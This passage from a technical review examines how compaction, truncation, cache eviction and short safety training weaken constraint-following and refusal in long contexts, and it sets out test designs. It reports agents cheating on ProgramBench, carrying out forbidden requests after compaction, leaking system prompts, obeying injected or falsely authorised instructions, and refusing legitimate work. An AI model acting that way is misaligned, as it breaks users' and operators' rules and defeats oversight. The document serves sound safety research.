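Here c_comp is the compliance rate with the compacted history, c_full is the rate with the full history and no constraint, and c_ub is the rate when the constraint appears directly after the summary. A score of 1 means compaction preserved the constraint's whole effect, and 0 means it preserved none. For gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt on Hermes Agent, the three rates were 60.7%, 46.1% and 98.4%, which gives a score of about 0.28.

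Compaction explains only part of the missing 72%. With the full history and the constraint still in the first message, compliance was only 65.1%. The formula would score even this uncompacted history at about 36%. Much of the gap therefore comes from a model making little use of an early rule in a long context.

A good summary may improve compliance by moving the rule into a much shorter context. GPT-5.4-mini's summaries under the Pi prompt kept 88.4% of the constraints, and compliance was 87.7%. The comparison is rough because those summaries came from longer histories and fewer trials.

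The multiple-choice format doesn't seem to have exaggerated the problem. In a smaller test with six constraints, the model wrote its own replies and tool calls. It complied 31.8% of the time when it had only the summary, and 99.7% of the time when the constraint was added after the summary.

### Stronger models and repeated compaction

Salle and colleagues found that more capable models also omit rules when summarising. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, which appear only in the first user message. Although the summarising prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules from its summaries, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

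The number of missing rules grew with repeated compaction, from 0.92 in the first summary to 1.93 in the tenth and 2.65 in the thirtieth. Each new summary builds on the previous one, so a missing rule stays missing unless someone repeats it. Part of the rise may reflect which models compacted most often. The missing rules can't explain why agents started cheating, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

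In 44 real coding sessions, summaries kept 81% of 269 user constraints, far more than in CONPACT, but the two figures measure different things. More than a third of the constraints in the real sessions described features to build, and summaries lost only 6.2% of those. An agent can often recover such requirements from its own files. Summaries lost 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone, and both kinds may exist only in the conversation.

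Chen measured the effect on behavior in seven models. With the full history in context, none of them broke a rule. After one compaction, they carried out 30% of the forbidden requests, and the rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. The summaries were deliberately short. When Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%.

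Most of the violations involved company policies. Compaction raised the violation rate for these policies by 50 points, compared with 6 points for widely recognised harms such as revealing secret keys, which safety training already teaches models to refuse. Compaction caused no extra violations when the policy was in the system message, which the software preserved, but it caused a 50-point increase when the same policy was a user instruction. Placing a rule early in the context is therefore dangerous mainly if the software is allowed to summarise it.

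### A separate register of constraints

Wang and colleagues propose keeping constraints out of the summary. After each user message, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks for instructions that should continue to apply and adds any new ones to a register. The model also receives the assistant's previous reply, to resolve phrases such as "do that going forward", and the existing register, to avoid duplicates. At compaction, the software attaches the register after the summary.

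| Dataset | Constraints in summary | Constraints in register | Compliance, summary alone | Compliance, with register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| OpenResearcher | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| WildChat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

The register puts the rules close to the next request, regardless of what the summariser keeps. Processing a 100,000-token history took at most 13 seconds.

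The procedure's main weakness is that it never removes entries from the register, although a constraint should stop applying when the user revokes it or its purpose ends. If a user first forbids deletions and later approves them, the register could contain both instructions. This would probably cause errors, because models usually followed outdated reminders in Zhu and Yuan's tests. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a similar problem with stored facts. Once earlier facts had reversed, memory that only accumulated entries did worse than no memory, while revoking contradicted entries preserved accuracy.

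Retention and compliance also don't measure how often the extractor misclassifies a one-time request as a lasting rule. Such errors could make an agent refuse legitimate work for the rest of the session.

Building the register only from user messages keeps out instructions in web pages and emails, unless a user pastes in a document that contains one. The register would then preserve the injected instruction and place it near the answer. This design also misses legitimate rules that arrive in a policy file. Recording the source of each entry may help. The survey reports that agents took unauthorised actions after condensing their memories and dropping the limits on how those memories could be used, and that storing an authority label with each memory eliminated these actions.

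Chen tested a related method, pinning, which reinserts the exact text of a rule after every compaction. It reduced violations to 0% in all seven models and added about 47 tokens. In a separate test with three models, a recent message that falsely claimed the operator's authority to cancel the rules raised violations to 17%. Labeling the pinned rules as impossible to override lowered the rate only to 10%. Chen concludes that the operator needs a channel outside the model's text to change rules securely.

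### Truncation

Truncation deletes old messages without summarising them, so position alone can determine which instructions survive. In CONPACT, keeping only the last five turns lost nearly every early constraint. In Chen's comparison of compaction methods, keeping only recent text led to the most violations (38%), while a method that also kept the oldest turn led to none.

Which part of a conversation gets truncated depends on the software. A developer's forum post, *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, quotes OpenAI's reference documentation, in which automatic truncation drops items from the beginning of the conversation. Another post, *Documentation issues*, quotes a version in which it drops them from the middle. A user's opening instruction would be among the first items removed under the first policy, but would probably be kept under the second.

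These results count against the survey's suggestion that rewriting text, rather than shortening it, causes constraint loss. The suggestion rests partly on an experiment in which replacing old tool results with placeholders worked as well as summarising. Salle and colleagues point out that this experiment measured task performance and always kept the original prompt, so the rules could not disappear.

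### Eviction from the key-value cache

A model stores the key and value vectors of earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the context, and some systems save memory by evicting entries. The transcript still contains the text, but the model can no longer attend to the evicted tokens. The entries for later tokens may retain some information from them, so an evicted rule may still have some influence.

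Eviction policies differ in which entries they keep. StreamingLLM selects purely by position, keeping a few tokens at the start and a window of recent ones. H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention, and SnapKV keeps those that get the most attention from the last few tokens, so both can inherit positional bias from attention.

Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested whether the order of instructions affects which one compression weakens. They gave Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B system prompts containing a task instruction and a rule against revealing the prompt, and compressed only the system prompt. When the confidentiality rule came first, most compression policies evicted more of it than of the task instruction. The models kept doing the task well but increasingly revealed the prompt. When the order was reversed, task performance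 declined much sooner. The models usually followed the later instruction better, although the size of the effect varied with the policy and the model.

At very high compression, the models revealed less again because they had lost the text they were supposed to protect. This would look like an improvement in a test that measured only leakage.

The researchers' remedy, fair eviction, removes the same fraction of each instruction. It improved a combined score for task accuracy and confidentiality with all five policies, by 0.22 for StreamingLLM on Llama3 but by less than 0.01 for H2O. The method requires software to identify where each instruction begins and ends, which is harder in a growing conversation than in a fixed system prompt.

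Refusal seems less vulnerable to the loss of old context when the harmful request comes at the end. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put safety instructions first, then 2,048 tokens of filler, then a harmful request. They then kept only the first four tokens and the final 30% of the cache. Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate fell from 98.0% to 80.5% when measured by a keyword test, but went from 99.0% to 99.5% when measured by a trained classifier. Human annotators agreed with the classifier in 53 of the 56 cases where the two measures differed, because the model was still refusing without the usual phrases.

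Removing the safety instructions entirely made little difference, so the refusals probably came from safety training and the request, which had not been evicted. But on a second set of harmful requests, the refusal rate measured by the classifier fell from 97.0% to 92.5%. *AnchorKV* (2026) also reports that safety behavior worsens when eviction removes a large part of the cache.

Cache eviction can remove the markers around instructions as well as the instructions themselves. *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need* (2026) found that eviction policies without protected positions discarded these markers, after which the model repeated unrelated fragments. With the best unprotected policy, the model scored only 12% of what it scored with a full cache. This failure is easy to notice, but the loss of a single confidentiality rule is not if the system otherwise works normally.

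## Whether safety training covers long and mixed contexts

Models break rules and carry out harmful requests even when they could still use the relevant text in their context. One possible reason is that developers teach refusal mostly in short conversations, so a request deep inside a 100,000-token context looks unlike anything the model learned to refuse.

### The usual order of training

Training usually has four stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text, mostly in sequences of a few thousand tokens. Context extension continues pretraining on much longer sequences, often with a change to the positional encoding. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to example prompts. In the last stage, preference training or reinforcement learning, it learns from comparisons or scores of its own answers.

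Safety examples enter mainly in the last two stages of training. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta describes fine-tuning on safe answers, then reinforcement learning with a separate model that scored answers for safety, and finally context distillation. In context distillation, the model answered prompts that included an added instruction to be safe, and Meta then trained it on those answers with the instruction removed.

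Context distillation moves a rule from the context window into the model's parameters, where later text can't dilute it. The model must still detect each harmful request, though, and Llama 2's safety examples could be no longer than its 4,096-token context window.

### What developers disclose

*Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on a model with a 256,000-token window, includes the text lengths for several stages:

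| Stage | Length of the training text | Safety content |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 8,000 tokens | Filters remove sexual and abusive material |
| Context extension | 32,000, then 128,000, then 256,000 tokens | None described |
| Long-context expert | 16,000 and 256,000 tokens | None described |
| Safety expert | Not given | Refusals, and answers to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones |
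| Final polishing | Not given | Preference training, which Cohere credits with the biggest safety gains |

The experts are six copies of the model that Cohere trained separately, for code, safety, retrieval, math, multilingual use and long contexts. It then merged them by taking a weighted average of their parameters:

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w₆θ₆, with w₁ + w₂ + … + w₆ = 1

One expert model had learned to refuse harmful requests, and another had learned to answer questions about long texts. The averaged model may or may not refuse a harmful request inside a long text, and Cohere doesn't report testing this. The safety tests it lists are XSTest, which measures excessive refusal, and internal datasets. Its long-context tests measure retrieval and question answering.

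Cohere also found that post-training generally damages long-context ability, because most experts train on short contexts. Merging an expert with the original model recovered much of the loss. Cohere doesn't say whether the safety expert trained on short contexts, but two details suggest it did. Cohere generated its long-context examples synthetically because people find them hard to annotate, and it lists safety among the areas that rely more on human annotation.

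Cohere lets business customers choose a stricter safety mode, which it sets through the system prompt. The extra strictness therefore depends on an instruction at the start of the context, and it could weaken as a conversation grows even if the refusals trained into the model don't.

Other developers have extended a model's window without any new safety training. In *From 128K to 4M*, Xu, Ping and colleagues (2025) extended the window of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, from 128,000 tokens to as many as 4 million. They continued pretraining on a billion tokens of long text, then fine-tuned the model on 100,000 general, math and coding examples, each shorter than 8,000 tokens, or 0.2% of the largest window. They acknowledge that their work "does not address safety alignment".

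The resulting models found a hidden number at every depth tested, in texts of up to 4 million tokens. The researchers didn't measure whether the models still refused harmful requests at those lengths. Their results also count against a simple version of the missing-data explanation, because short fine-tuning examples were enough for strong scores on long-context benchmarks. Short safety examples might carry over to long contexts too.

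Some recent research still uses short contexts for safety training. In one stage of *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026), the model being trained had a context of 4,096 tokens. The study's reinforcement learning runs used 9,100 examples, 6,100 of them about safety.

Meta did address long contexts in an older model, Llama 3. Anil, Durmus and colleagues had found in *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) that standard training did not remove safety failures that grow with context length. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) also describes long-context models as vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaking "without targeted mitigation", and Meta added one. In another part of Llama 3's training, annotators wrote system prompts, mainly about length, format, tone and persona, and checked whether the model kept following them throughout a conversation.

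Most laboratories do not publish the length of their safety examples, or the position and source of the harmful text in them. It is plausible that most safety examples are short, but this has not been established, and a laboratory may train on long ones without disclosing it.

### A direct test of long safety data

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the missing-data explanation by training models on long safety examples. Their dataset, *LongSafety*, shares its name with the unrelated Tsinghua benchmark that tested requests before and after a document.

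The dataset has 17,000 examples with an average length of 40,900 tokens. Each one pairs a long context and a question with a safe response. In five of the eight tasks, the context is harmless and the problem lies in the question. Two tasks have harmful passages in otherwise harmless text, and in the last one the whole context is harmful.

To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about texts averaging 41,900 tokens. The four options typically represent misunderstanding the task, failing to find the relevant text, recognizing the harm but responding unsafely, and responding safely. The main score is the percentage of safe choices, so random guessing would score about 25%. Training on the dataset raised this score by 3 to 15 points in all six models tested.

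The comparison with short safety data is more informative. For two models, Huang and colleagues mixed several safety datasets with the same general long-context data in equal parts. One of these datasets contained the *LongSafety* questions and responses without the long contexts.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| General long data and HH-RLHF (short safety data) | 44.7% | 52.3% |
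| General long data and BeaverTails (short safety data) | 46.4% | 50.8% |
| General long data and *LongSafety* without its contexts | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| General long data and full *LongSafety* | 54.5% | 63.7% |

Huang and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that short safety data plus general long data can't replace long safety data. When the short examples covered the same tasks, they produced more than 60% of the full improvement in both models, and the long contexts added only 4 to 5 points. With 1,000 questions and apparently one training run per condition, a difference that small in a single model could be chance, although the agreement between the two models makes it more credible.

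Training with the long contexts helped far more on short prompts than on long ones. On SALAD-Bench, a set of short harmful requests strengthened with attack techniques, Llama scored 33.7 after training with the long contexts and 13.8 without them. Qwen scored 35.7 and 14.7. The long examples may have taught the models to be more careful in general, or to recognize harm surrounded by other material. If they had helped only by covering lengths missing from earlier training, they should have helped most on long texts.

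### Transfer to other tasks and lengths

The table shows the percentage of safe choices before and after training on *LongSafety* alone. The last column shows the results when the researchers raised the maximum length of the test texts from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Tasks in the training data | New tasks | All tasks, 128,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6 → 41.1 | 44.9 → 56.9 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
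| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.9 → 49.6 | 45.3 → 53.9 | 43.7 → 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.0 → 62.2 | 46.4 → 69.4 | 49.6 → 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.2 → 53.4 | 28.4 → 35.7 | 37.3 → 45.5 |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 39.0 → 41.0 | 42.2 → 51.3 | 40.4 → 46.0 |
| InternLM3-8B | 57.8 → 60.3 | 42.2 → 53.7 | 49.2 → 56.7 |

Scores rose by an average of 12 points on new tasks but only about 1 point on the tasks in the training data. This is unexpected, because models usually improve most on the tasks they are trained on. Training on written responses may not help much with multiple-choice versions of the same tasks, or the models may have become more likely to choose whichever option sounds safest. Huang and colleagues checked that general ability had not declined, but they didn't test whether the models began refusing harmless requests.

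Llama-3.2-3B was an exception to the general improvement. It got worse on the trained tasks and fell from 52.5% to 43.5% on partly harmful contexts, which are closest to a real mixture of documents.

The results for longer texts are weaker evidence than they seem. The test texts average 41,900 tokens, so few of them can be close to 128,000. Scores with limits of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens differed by at most 1.5 points, which is consistent with the higher limit affecting only a few texts. At the 32,000-token limit, the researchers shortened texts by cutting the middle, which could remove the passage a question was about. Training used the same 32,000-token limit, although the average example was longer.

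The same training may also affect models in different ways. When Llama-3.1-8B recognized the harm in a question, it chose the safe response 69% of the time before training and 70% after, so its improvement came almost entirely from recognizing harm more often. For Qwen2.5-7B, that figure rose from 73% to 87%, so it also became better at choosing the safe response once it recognized the harm.

Most of the improvement came within the first 400 training steps, or about 3,200 examples. If the benefit is real, a developer wouldn't need a very large dataset to get it. But Huang and colleagues didn't report results by the depth of the harmful text, so their experiment can't show whether training made safety more consistent across positions.

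### Contexts that contain tools

A real context can differ from a short safety example in more than length. An agent's context also contains tool descriptions and tool results. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding tools changes refusal when the underlying request stays the same. They gave eight open models harmful requests from AgentHarm, the benchmark that Hadeliya and colleagues used with padding.

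The table shows refusal rates for five of the models. In the second condition, the system prompt described the model as an agent but offered no tools. In the third, the model had tools but was instructed to answer in ordinary prose. In the last, it was instructed to call a tool.

| Model | Ordinary conversation | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools available, prose requested | Tool call requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
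| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

The eight models' refusal rates fell by 16 to 84 points between the first and last conditions. The agent prompt alone made little difference. Making tools available accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop, even when the models weren't instructed to call them. Models with nearly identical refusal rates in conversation differed greatly once they could act.

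To find out whether the models had stopped recognizing harm, Rodríguez and colleagues examined their activations just before the first token of the answer. They averaged the activation vectors for harmful requests and for harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages. This gives a direction in the model's activation space that represents harm:

d = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

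The dot product of a new activation vector with the direction d measures the strength of the harm signal. A direction calculated from ordinary conversations also separated harmful from harmless requests when tools were present, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91, so the activations still contained information about harm.

All eight models had a higher threshold for refusing with tools than in ordinary conversation. In ordinary conversation, they refused most requests even when the harm signal was fairly weak. With tools, they rarely refused below a certain signal strength and often refused above it. For the third of requests with the weakest signal, the refusal rate was 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than without.

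This fits a failure to act on detected harm better than a failure to detect it. However, the signal is not identical in conversations and tool contexts. The harm directions from the two had cosine similarities of 0.22 to 0.71, where 1 means the same direction, and they depended on partly different neurons.

The experiment has some gaps. The researchers used a language model to judge conversational answers but looked for tool calls in the other conditions, so the two refusal rates don't measure exactly the same thing. They turned off the models' reasoning where possible, although extra reasoning improved refusal in Fu and colleagues' tests. They also didn't test replacing the tool descriptions with equally long text, so the added length could have contributed to the lower refusal rate. Length is probably not the main cause, because the instruction to call a tool lowered refusal much further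 while adding very little text.

Rodríguez and colleagues can't tell which stage of training caused the shift. One possibility is that tool-use training mostly rewards carrying out requests. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes multi-step tool examples that combine a system prompt, a user's request, tool calls and their outputs, so they resemble real agent contexts. These examples train the model to call the right tool, and others train it to skip tools for simple questions. Neither set trains it to refuse harmful actions. Meta may have trained such refusals separately, but a model that had learned to associate tools with compliance would behave much as Llama-3.1-8B did.

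### Position inside the answer

Safety data can also lack examples of refusals that begin partway through an answer. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, found that phrases such as "Sorry" consistently come within the first few tokens of safe responses in training data. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) also found, in a sample of 256 examples from a safety dataset, that most of those with a refusal began with it and then gave the reason.

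Models trained on such data also tend to refuse at the start of a response. Under six kinds of attack, 478 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's 480 refusals began within the first five tokens. Models therefore get little training in stopping after they have started to comply, which could matter for agents that detect harm only partway through a task.

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Decoupled Refusal Training, places the beginning of a harmful answer, of random length, before the safe response. It rewards the model for producing the safe response but not the harmful beginning. A second objective rewards switching to refusal at every position in a harmful answer. Compared with ordinary safety training, this lowered the average attack success rate of Mistral's 8×7B model from 79.1% to 8.7%, with almost no change in helpfulness.

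The result shows that training on more positions can make refusal less dependent on position. But it concerns positions in the model's answer, and varying a request's position in a long document may not work as well.

### OpenAI's changes for long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long interactions. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes changes that address part of the problem. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, where an ordinary request can become dangerous given something the user wrote much earlier.

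OpenAI updated its policies and trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs within a conversation. It also introduced safety summaries, short factual notes that carry relevant information from one conversation to another. A model trained for safety reasoning writes these notes. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

The company measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response in difficult simulated cases:

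| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Long single conversations | Improved by 50% | Improved by 16% |
| Across conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | Improved by 39% | Improved by 52% |

These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, which OpenAI doesn't give. If 40% of responses were safe at first, a 50% improvement could mean 60% or 90%, depending on whether the improvement is relative or in percentage points. OpenAI also doesn't say how long the conversations were or where in them the warning signs appeared.

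In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a summary could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations. Users had no meaningful preference between everyday responses written with and without the summaries.

The improvement in single conversations is some evidence that targeted training helps when danger emerges over many messages. It doesn't show that a lack of such training caused the original problem, because OpenAI also changed its policies. The summaries address a different weakness by supplying information that would otherwise be missing from the context, much as a register of constraints restores a rule that compaction removed.

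### Missing data, weak long-context ability, or too little caution

If missing safety data is the cause, adding long and mixed safety examples should help. Huang and colleagues found a 4-to-5-point benefit from long contexts, which fits this explanation, as do OpenAI's results. The strongest evidence comes from classifiers. Chen and colleagues didn't retrain the guardrails they tested, but Kramár and colleagues eliminated most of one probe's missed attacks by retraining it on long prompts. That result may not carry over to assistants, which must decide how to respond to harm as well as detect it.

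Models that are generally weak in long contexts could fail in the same ways even with ideal safety data. This is plausible because Cohere found that post-training damages long-context ability, and Grok 4 Fast failed at harmless tasks in very long contexts. But general weakness can't explain why models that could combine scattered passages still complied with harmful objectives, or why tools reduced refusal in short contexts.

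The third explanation is a conflict between helpfulness and caution. If most long or tool-filled training examples reward completing the task, the model may learn to require stronger evidence of harm before refusing in such contexts. This explanation predicts the shifted thresholds that Rodríguez and colleagues found. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that larger safety gains from training on refusals came with larger losses of general ability, whichever of three general datasets was mixed in. This gives developers a reason to limit refusal training, but it doesn't show that models become less cautious as contexts grow.

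The explanations overlap, because a shortage of long safety examples could itself cause the conflict. If all the long texts in training are harmless, the model is not trained to be cautious with long texts. Missing data and excessive helpfulness seem more likely than general weakness to explain failures in models that handle long harmless tasks well. General weakness probably matters more in small models and near the limit of the context window.

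An experiment could separate the explanations by training several copies of one long-context model that has had no safety training. Every copy would get the same harmful requests, safe responses and amount of training. The copies would differ in whether the safety examples stand alone or inside long mixed contexts, whether the general examples are short or long, and how many of the long examples call for a refusal.

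| Explanation | Change that should improve refusal in long contexts most | Expected side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missing safety data | Placing the safety examples in long mixed contexts | Little change on harmless tasks |
| General weakness | Adding long general tasks | Better performance on harmless long tasks |
| Helpfulness outweighs caution | Raising the proportion of long examples that call for refusal | More refusals of harmless requests |

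Each copy would need tests with harmful and harmless requests at the same lengths and positions. Training could also leave out some positions, such as the middle of the context. If refusal improved there too, the model would have learned something more general than refusing at the trained positions.

Comparisons also need to control for the order of training. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), researchers taught models to refuse both harmful requests and questions they couldn't answer. Training on harmful requests first substantially reduced general ability and factual accuracy, while the reverse order preserved both. If one model has safety training before context extension and another has it afterward, a comparison could therefore confuse the effects of order and length, unless both models had the same examples.

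Measuring the harm signal in each copy would also help show what the training changed. If long safety examples strengthened the signal, the model would have learned to detect harm it had previously missed. If the signal stayed the same but the model began refusing at a lower signal level, the training would have made it more cautious instead.

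## How to test safety behavior across positions

To find out whether position affects safety behavior, a tester puts the same text at different positions in the context, keeps everything else as constant as possible, and checks that no failure has a simpler explanation than position. Most published experiments do only part of this.

### The item and its placements

The item is the text whose position the tester varies. It can be a standing instruction, a harmful request that should trigger a refusal, or an injected instruction. The model behaves safely if it follows the standing instruction when a later request conflicts with it, refuses the harmful request, or does not act on the injected instruction. Testers should report results for each type of item separately, because placing the item late can make a model more likely to refuse a harmful request but also more likely to act on an injected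 instruction.

The basic design crosses several depths with several lengths. For an item of s tokens in a context of L tokens, the tester chooses the fraction r of the padding that comes before the item. The item's position is then

depth = r(L − s) / L, distance = (1 − r)(L − s)

Chen and colleagues used this rule for LongGuard's five positions, but the same r can mean different depths in texts of different lengths. At r = 100%, a 100-word passage starts 61% of the way into a 256-word text and 99.7% of the way into a 32,768-word text. In the shorter text, the five placements start only 39 words apart, so they overlap. Part of the growing gap that Chen and colleagues found between the edges and the middle could therefore come from the placements moving apart as texts get longer. Reporting the number of tokens before and after the item avoids this ambiguity.

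Length also needs two figures: the number of tokens and, as in the tests by Veseli and colleagues, the fraction of the model's window.

The same item makes up a smaller share of a longer context, so testing every combination of depth and length doesn't separate the effect of length from that of dilution. One solution is to hold the share constant, for example at 1%, by using a 200-token item in a 20,000-token context and a block of ten copies in a 200,000-token context.

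Three other features should vary, at least in part of the test:

- **Padding type.** In tests by Hadeliya and colleagues, GPT-4.1-nano completed most of the harmful tasks' steps when the padding was fiction, fewer with related Wikipedia articles, fewer still with random tokens, and fewest with descriptions of other tasks. At least one type of padding should resemble real use, such as a mixture of documents, code and tool results.
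- **Message role.** In LongPIBench, Liu and colleagues put the task instruction and the document together in the user message for Qwen models, but put the instruction in the system message for GPT models. A difference between these models could therefore come from the roles.
- **Order.** The user's request can come before or after the document, which changes its distance from both the item and the answer.

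Changing one feature of a test, such as the number of targets, can accidentally change another, such as their position. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a recall test in which a model found every target in 25% of trials with four targets but 85% of trials with eight, even though more targets should have made the task harder. The placement program had put more of the eight targets near the end of the context, where the model found them more easily. The researchers discarded the result and used fixed positions instead.

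The same test items should appear at every position, surrounded by the same padding text split at different points. Otherwise, safety behavior may look worse at one position only because the items there were harder.

### Controls

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| The item alone, without padding | The model fails on this item even in a short context |
| Harmless look-alikes at the same positions | The model refuses nearly everything in long contexts |
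| The padding alone | The padding itself causes the refusal or unwanted action |
| A question about what the item said | The software cut the item off, or the model couldn't find it |
| A harmless task that needs the same skills | The model can no longer do such work at this length |
| The item repeated until it fills the context | Length causes the failure even without dilution |
| A separate count of invalid outputs | Missing or malformed answers pass for safe or unsafe behavior |

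The padding-alone control matters most for injections, because a model may do what the attacker wants even without one. In LongPIBench, GPT-4o approved 27% of code changes both with and without a simple injection asking for approval, so the attack had no measurable effect. A defense can also shift this baseline, so each defense needs its own. When Liu and colleagues repeated the user's request after the document, Llama-3.1-8B's approval rate for code without an injection rose from 13% to 28%.

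Harmless look-alikes are requests that resemble the harmful ones but that the model should answer. Without them in the test, a model that refuses everything beyond 100,000 tokens would get a perfect safety score. *Not All Needles Are Found* uses the term "Safety Tax" for the recall and reasoning that a model loses through excessive refusal. If the look-alikes require the same skills as the harmful requests, testers can use them as two controls by scoring both refusal and correct completion.

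The recall question should go to a separate copy of the conversation, as in Zhu and Yuan's experiment. A correct answer shows that the text reached the model. A wrong answer could mean either truncation or poor recall, and the provider's reported input token count helps tell them apart.

Repeating the item can't measure position, which is why Veseli and colleagues left repeated text out of their position test.

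Invalid outputs can account for most of a low detection rate. In one of LongGuard's additional tests, the guardrail YuFeng-XGuard-8B detected only 10.6% of harmful inputs. Chen and colleagues found that 88.1% of its outputs had no valid label, because the many examples in the input had disrupted its answer format. A missing label may still let harmful text through, but it needs a different fix from an incorrect "safe" label.

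### Four measures

Suppose that a test has N items and K positions, and that yᵢₖ is 1 if the model behaves safely on item i at position k and 0 otherwise. The safe rate at position k is

pₖ = (y₁ₖ + y₂ₖ + … + yₙₖ) / N, with n = N

Four measures summarise the results:

- The mean safe rate is the average of the K values of pₖ.
- The lowest rate is the smallest pₖ.
- The spread is the largest pₖ minus the smallest.
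- The all-positions-safe rate is the fraction of items on which the model behaves safely at all K positions.

The table shows three models with the same mean over five positions.

| Pattern | Mean | Lowest | Spread | All-positions-safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% at every position, same items fail each time | 95% | 95% | 0 points | 95% |
| 95% at every position, failures independent | 95% | 95% | 0 points | 77% |
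| 100% at four positions, 75% at the fifth | 95% | 75% | 25 points | 75% |

The second model's all-positions-safe rate is 0.95⁵, or 77%. Its mean, lowest rate and spread match the first model's, yet it behaves unsafely in at least one position on almost a quarter of the items. This matters when an attacker can try several positions or users put the same material in different places.

The all-positions-safe rate also depends on how many positions are tested. If a model is safe 95% of the time at each position and failures are independent, the rate is 86% for three positions and 63% for nine, so results are comparable only between tests with the same number of positions. Lu and colleagues' score for safety in both orders is this rate for two positions.

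Random variation between runs can lower the share of items that a model handles safely at all five positions, even if position has no effect. If a model has a 5% chance of failing on each run, independently of the others, it will handle about 77% of items safely in all five runs, even at a single position. Testers should therefore also run the same items five times at one position and calculate how often all five runs are safe. Position makes a difference only if the rate across five positions is lower than this baseline.

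### Differences that arise by chance

The lowest observed rate across positions tends to make a model look worse than it is. If the true safe rate is 90% at each of five positions, and the tester uses a separate sample of 100 items for each, then each observed rate has a standard deviation of 3 points. The lowest of the five averages about 86.5%, and the gap between the highest and lowest averages about 7 points, although the true gap is zero. Using the same items at every position usually reduces this error because the results tend to rise and fall together, but doesn't remove it.

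One remedy is to identify the worst position with one set of items, then measure the rate at that position again with new items. Another is to widen the confidence intervals. With 99% intervals at each of five positions, the chance that at least one interval excludes the true rate at its position is at most about 5%.

Pairing makes comparisons between two positions more precise. Suppose that among 500 items, 40 fail only in the middle and 15 fail only at the end. McNemar's test ignores the items with the same result at both positions and asks whether the other 55 divide more unevenly than chance would explain:

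χ² = (40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) = 11.4

If position made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one test in 1,000. The safe rate is 5 percentage points lower in the middle of the context window, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 8 points.

If another 100 items fail at both positions, the failure rates are 28% in the middle and 23% at the end. A standard test that treats these as two separate samples gives a p-value of 0.07, so it misses the effect at the usual 0.05 threshold. A tester who compares all ten pairs of five positions needs a threshold of about 0.005, which the paired result still meets.

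These calculations assume independent items, but many benchmarks contain variants of the same few items. The AgentHarm set that Hadeliya and colleagues drew from has 176 samples but only 44 distinct tasks. In CONPACT, Wang and colleagues combined 15 constraints with 50 histories to get 750 trials for each dataset. If results for the same constraint were correlated at only 0.1, those trials would give about as much information as 127 independent ones. Testers can account for this by resampling whole tasks, constraints or histories when they calculate intervals.

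A model with no failures on 100 independent items could still have a true failure rate of about 3%, and ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 items. A result at one position also can't rule out failures at another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions, in an update about its alignment tests, that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

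### Repeated runs and unreliable judges

Language models often sample their answers at random, so a failure may appear in one run and not in the next. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents on long tasks, reports Fail@k, the fraction of test configurations in which at least one of k runs ends in an unsafe completion. This rate rose for every model as k increased. Adding runs can never lower it, and a 5% chance of failure per run becomes a 40% chance of at least one failure over ten independent runs. Comparisons between positions therefore need the same k.

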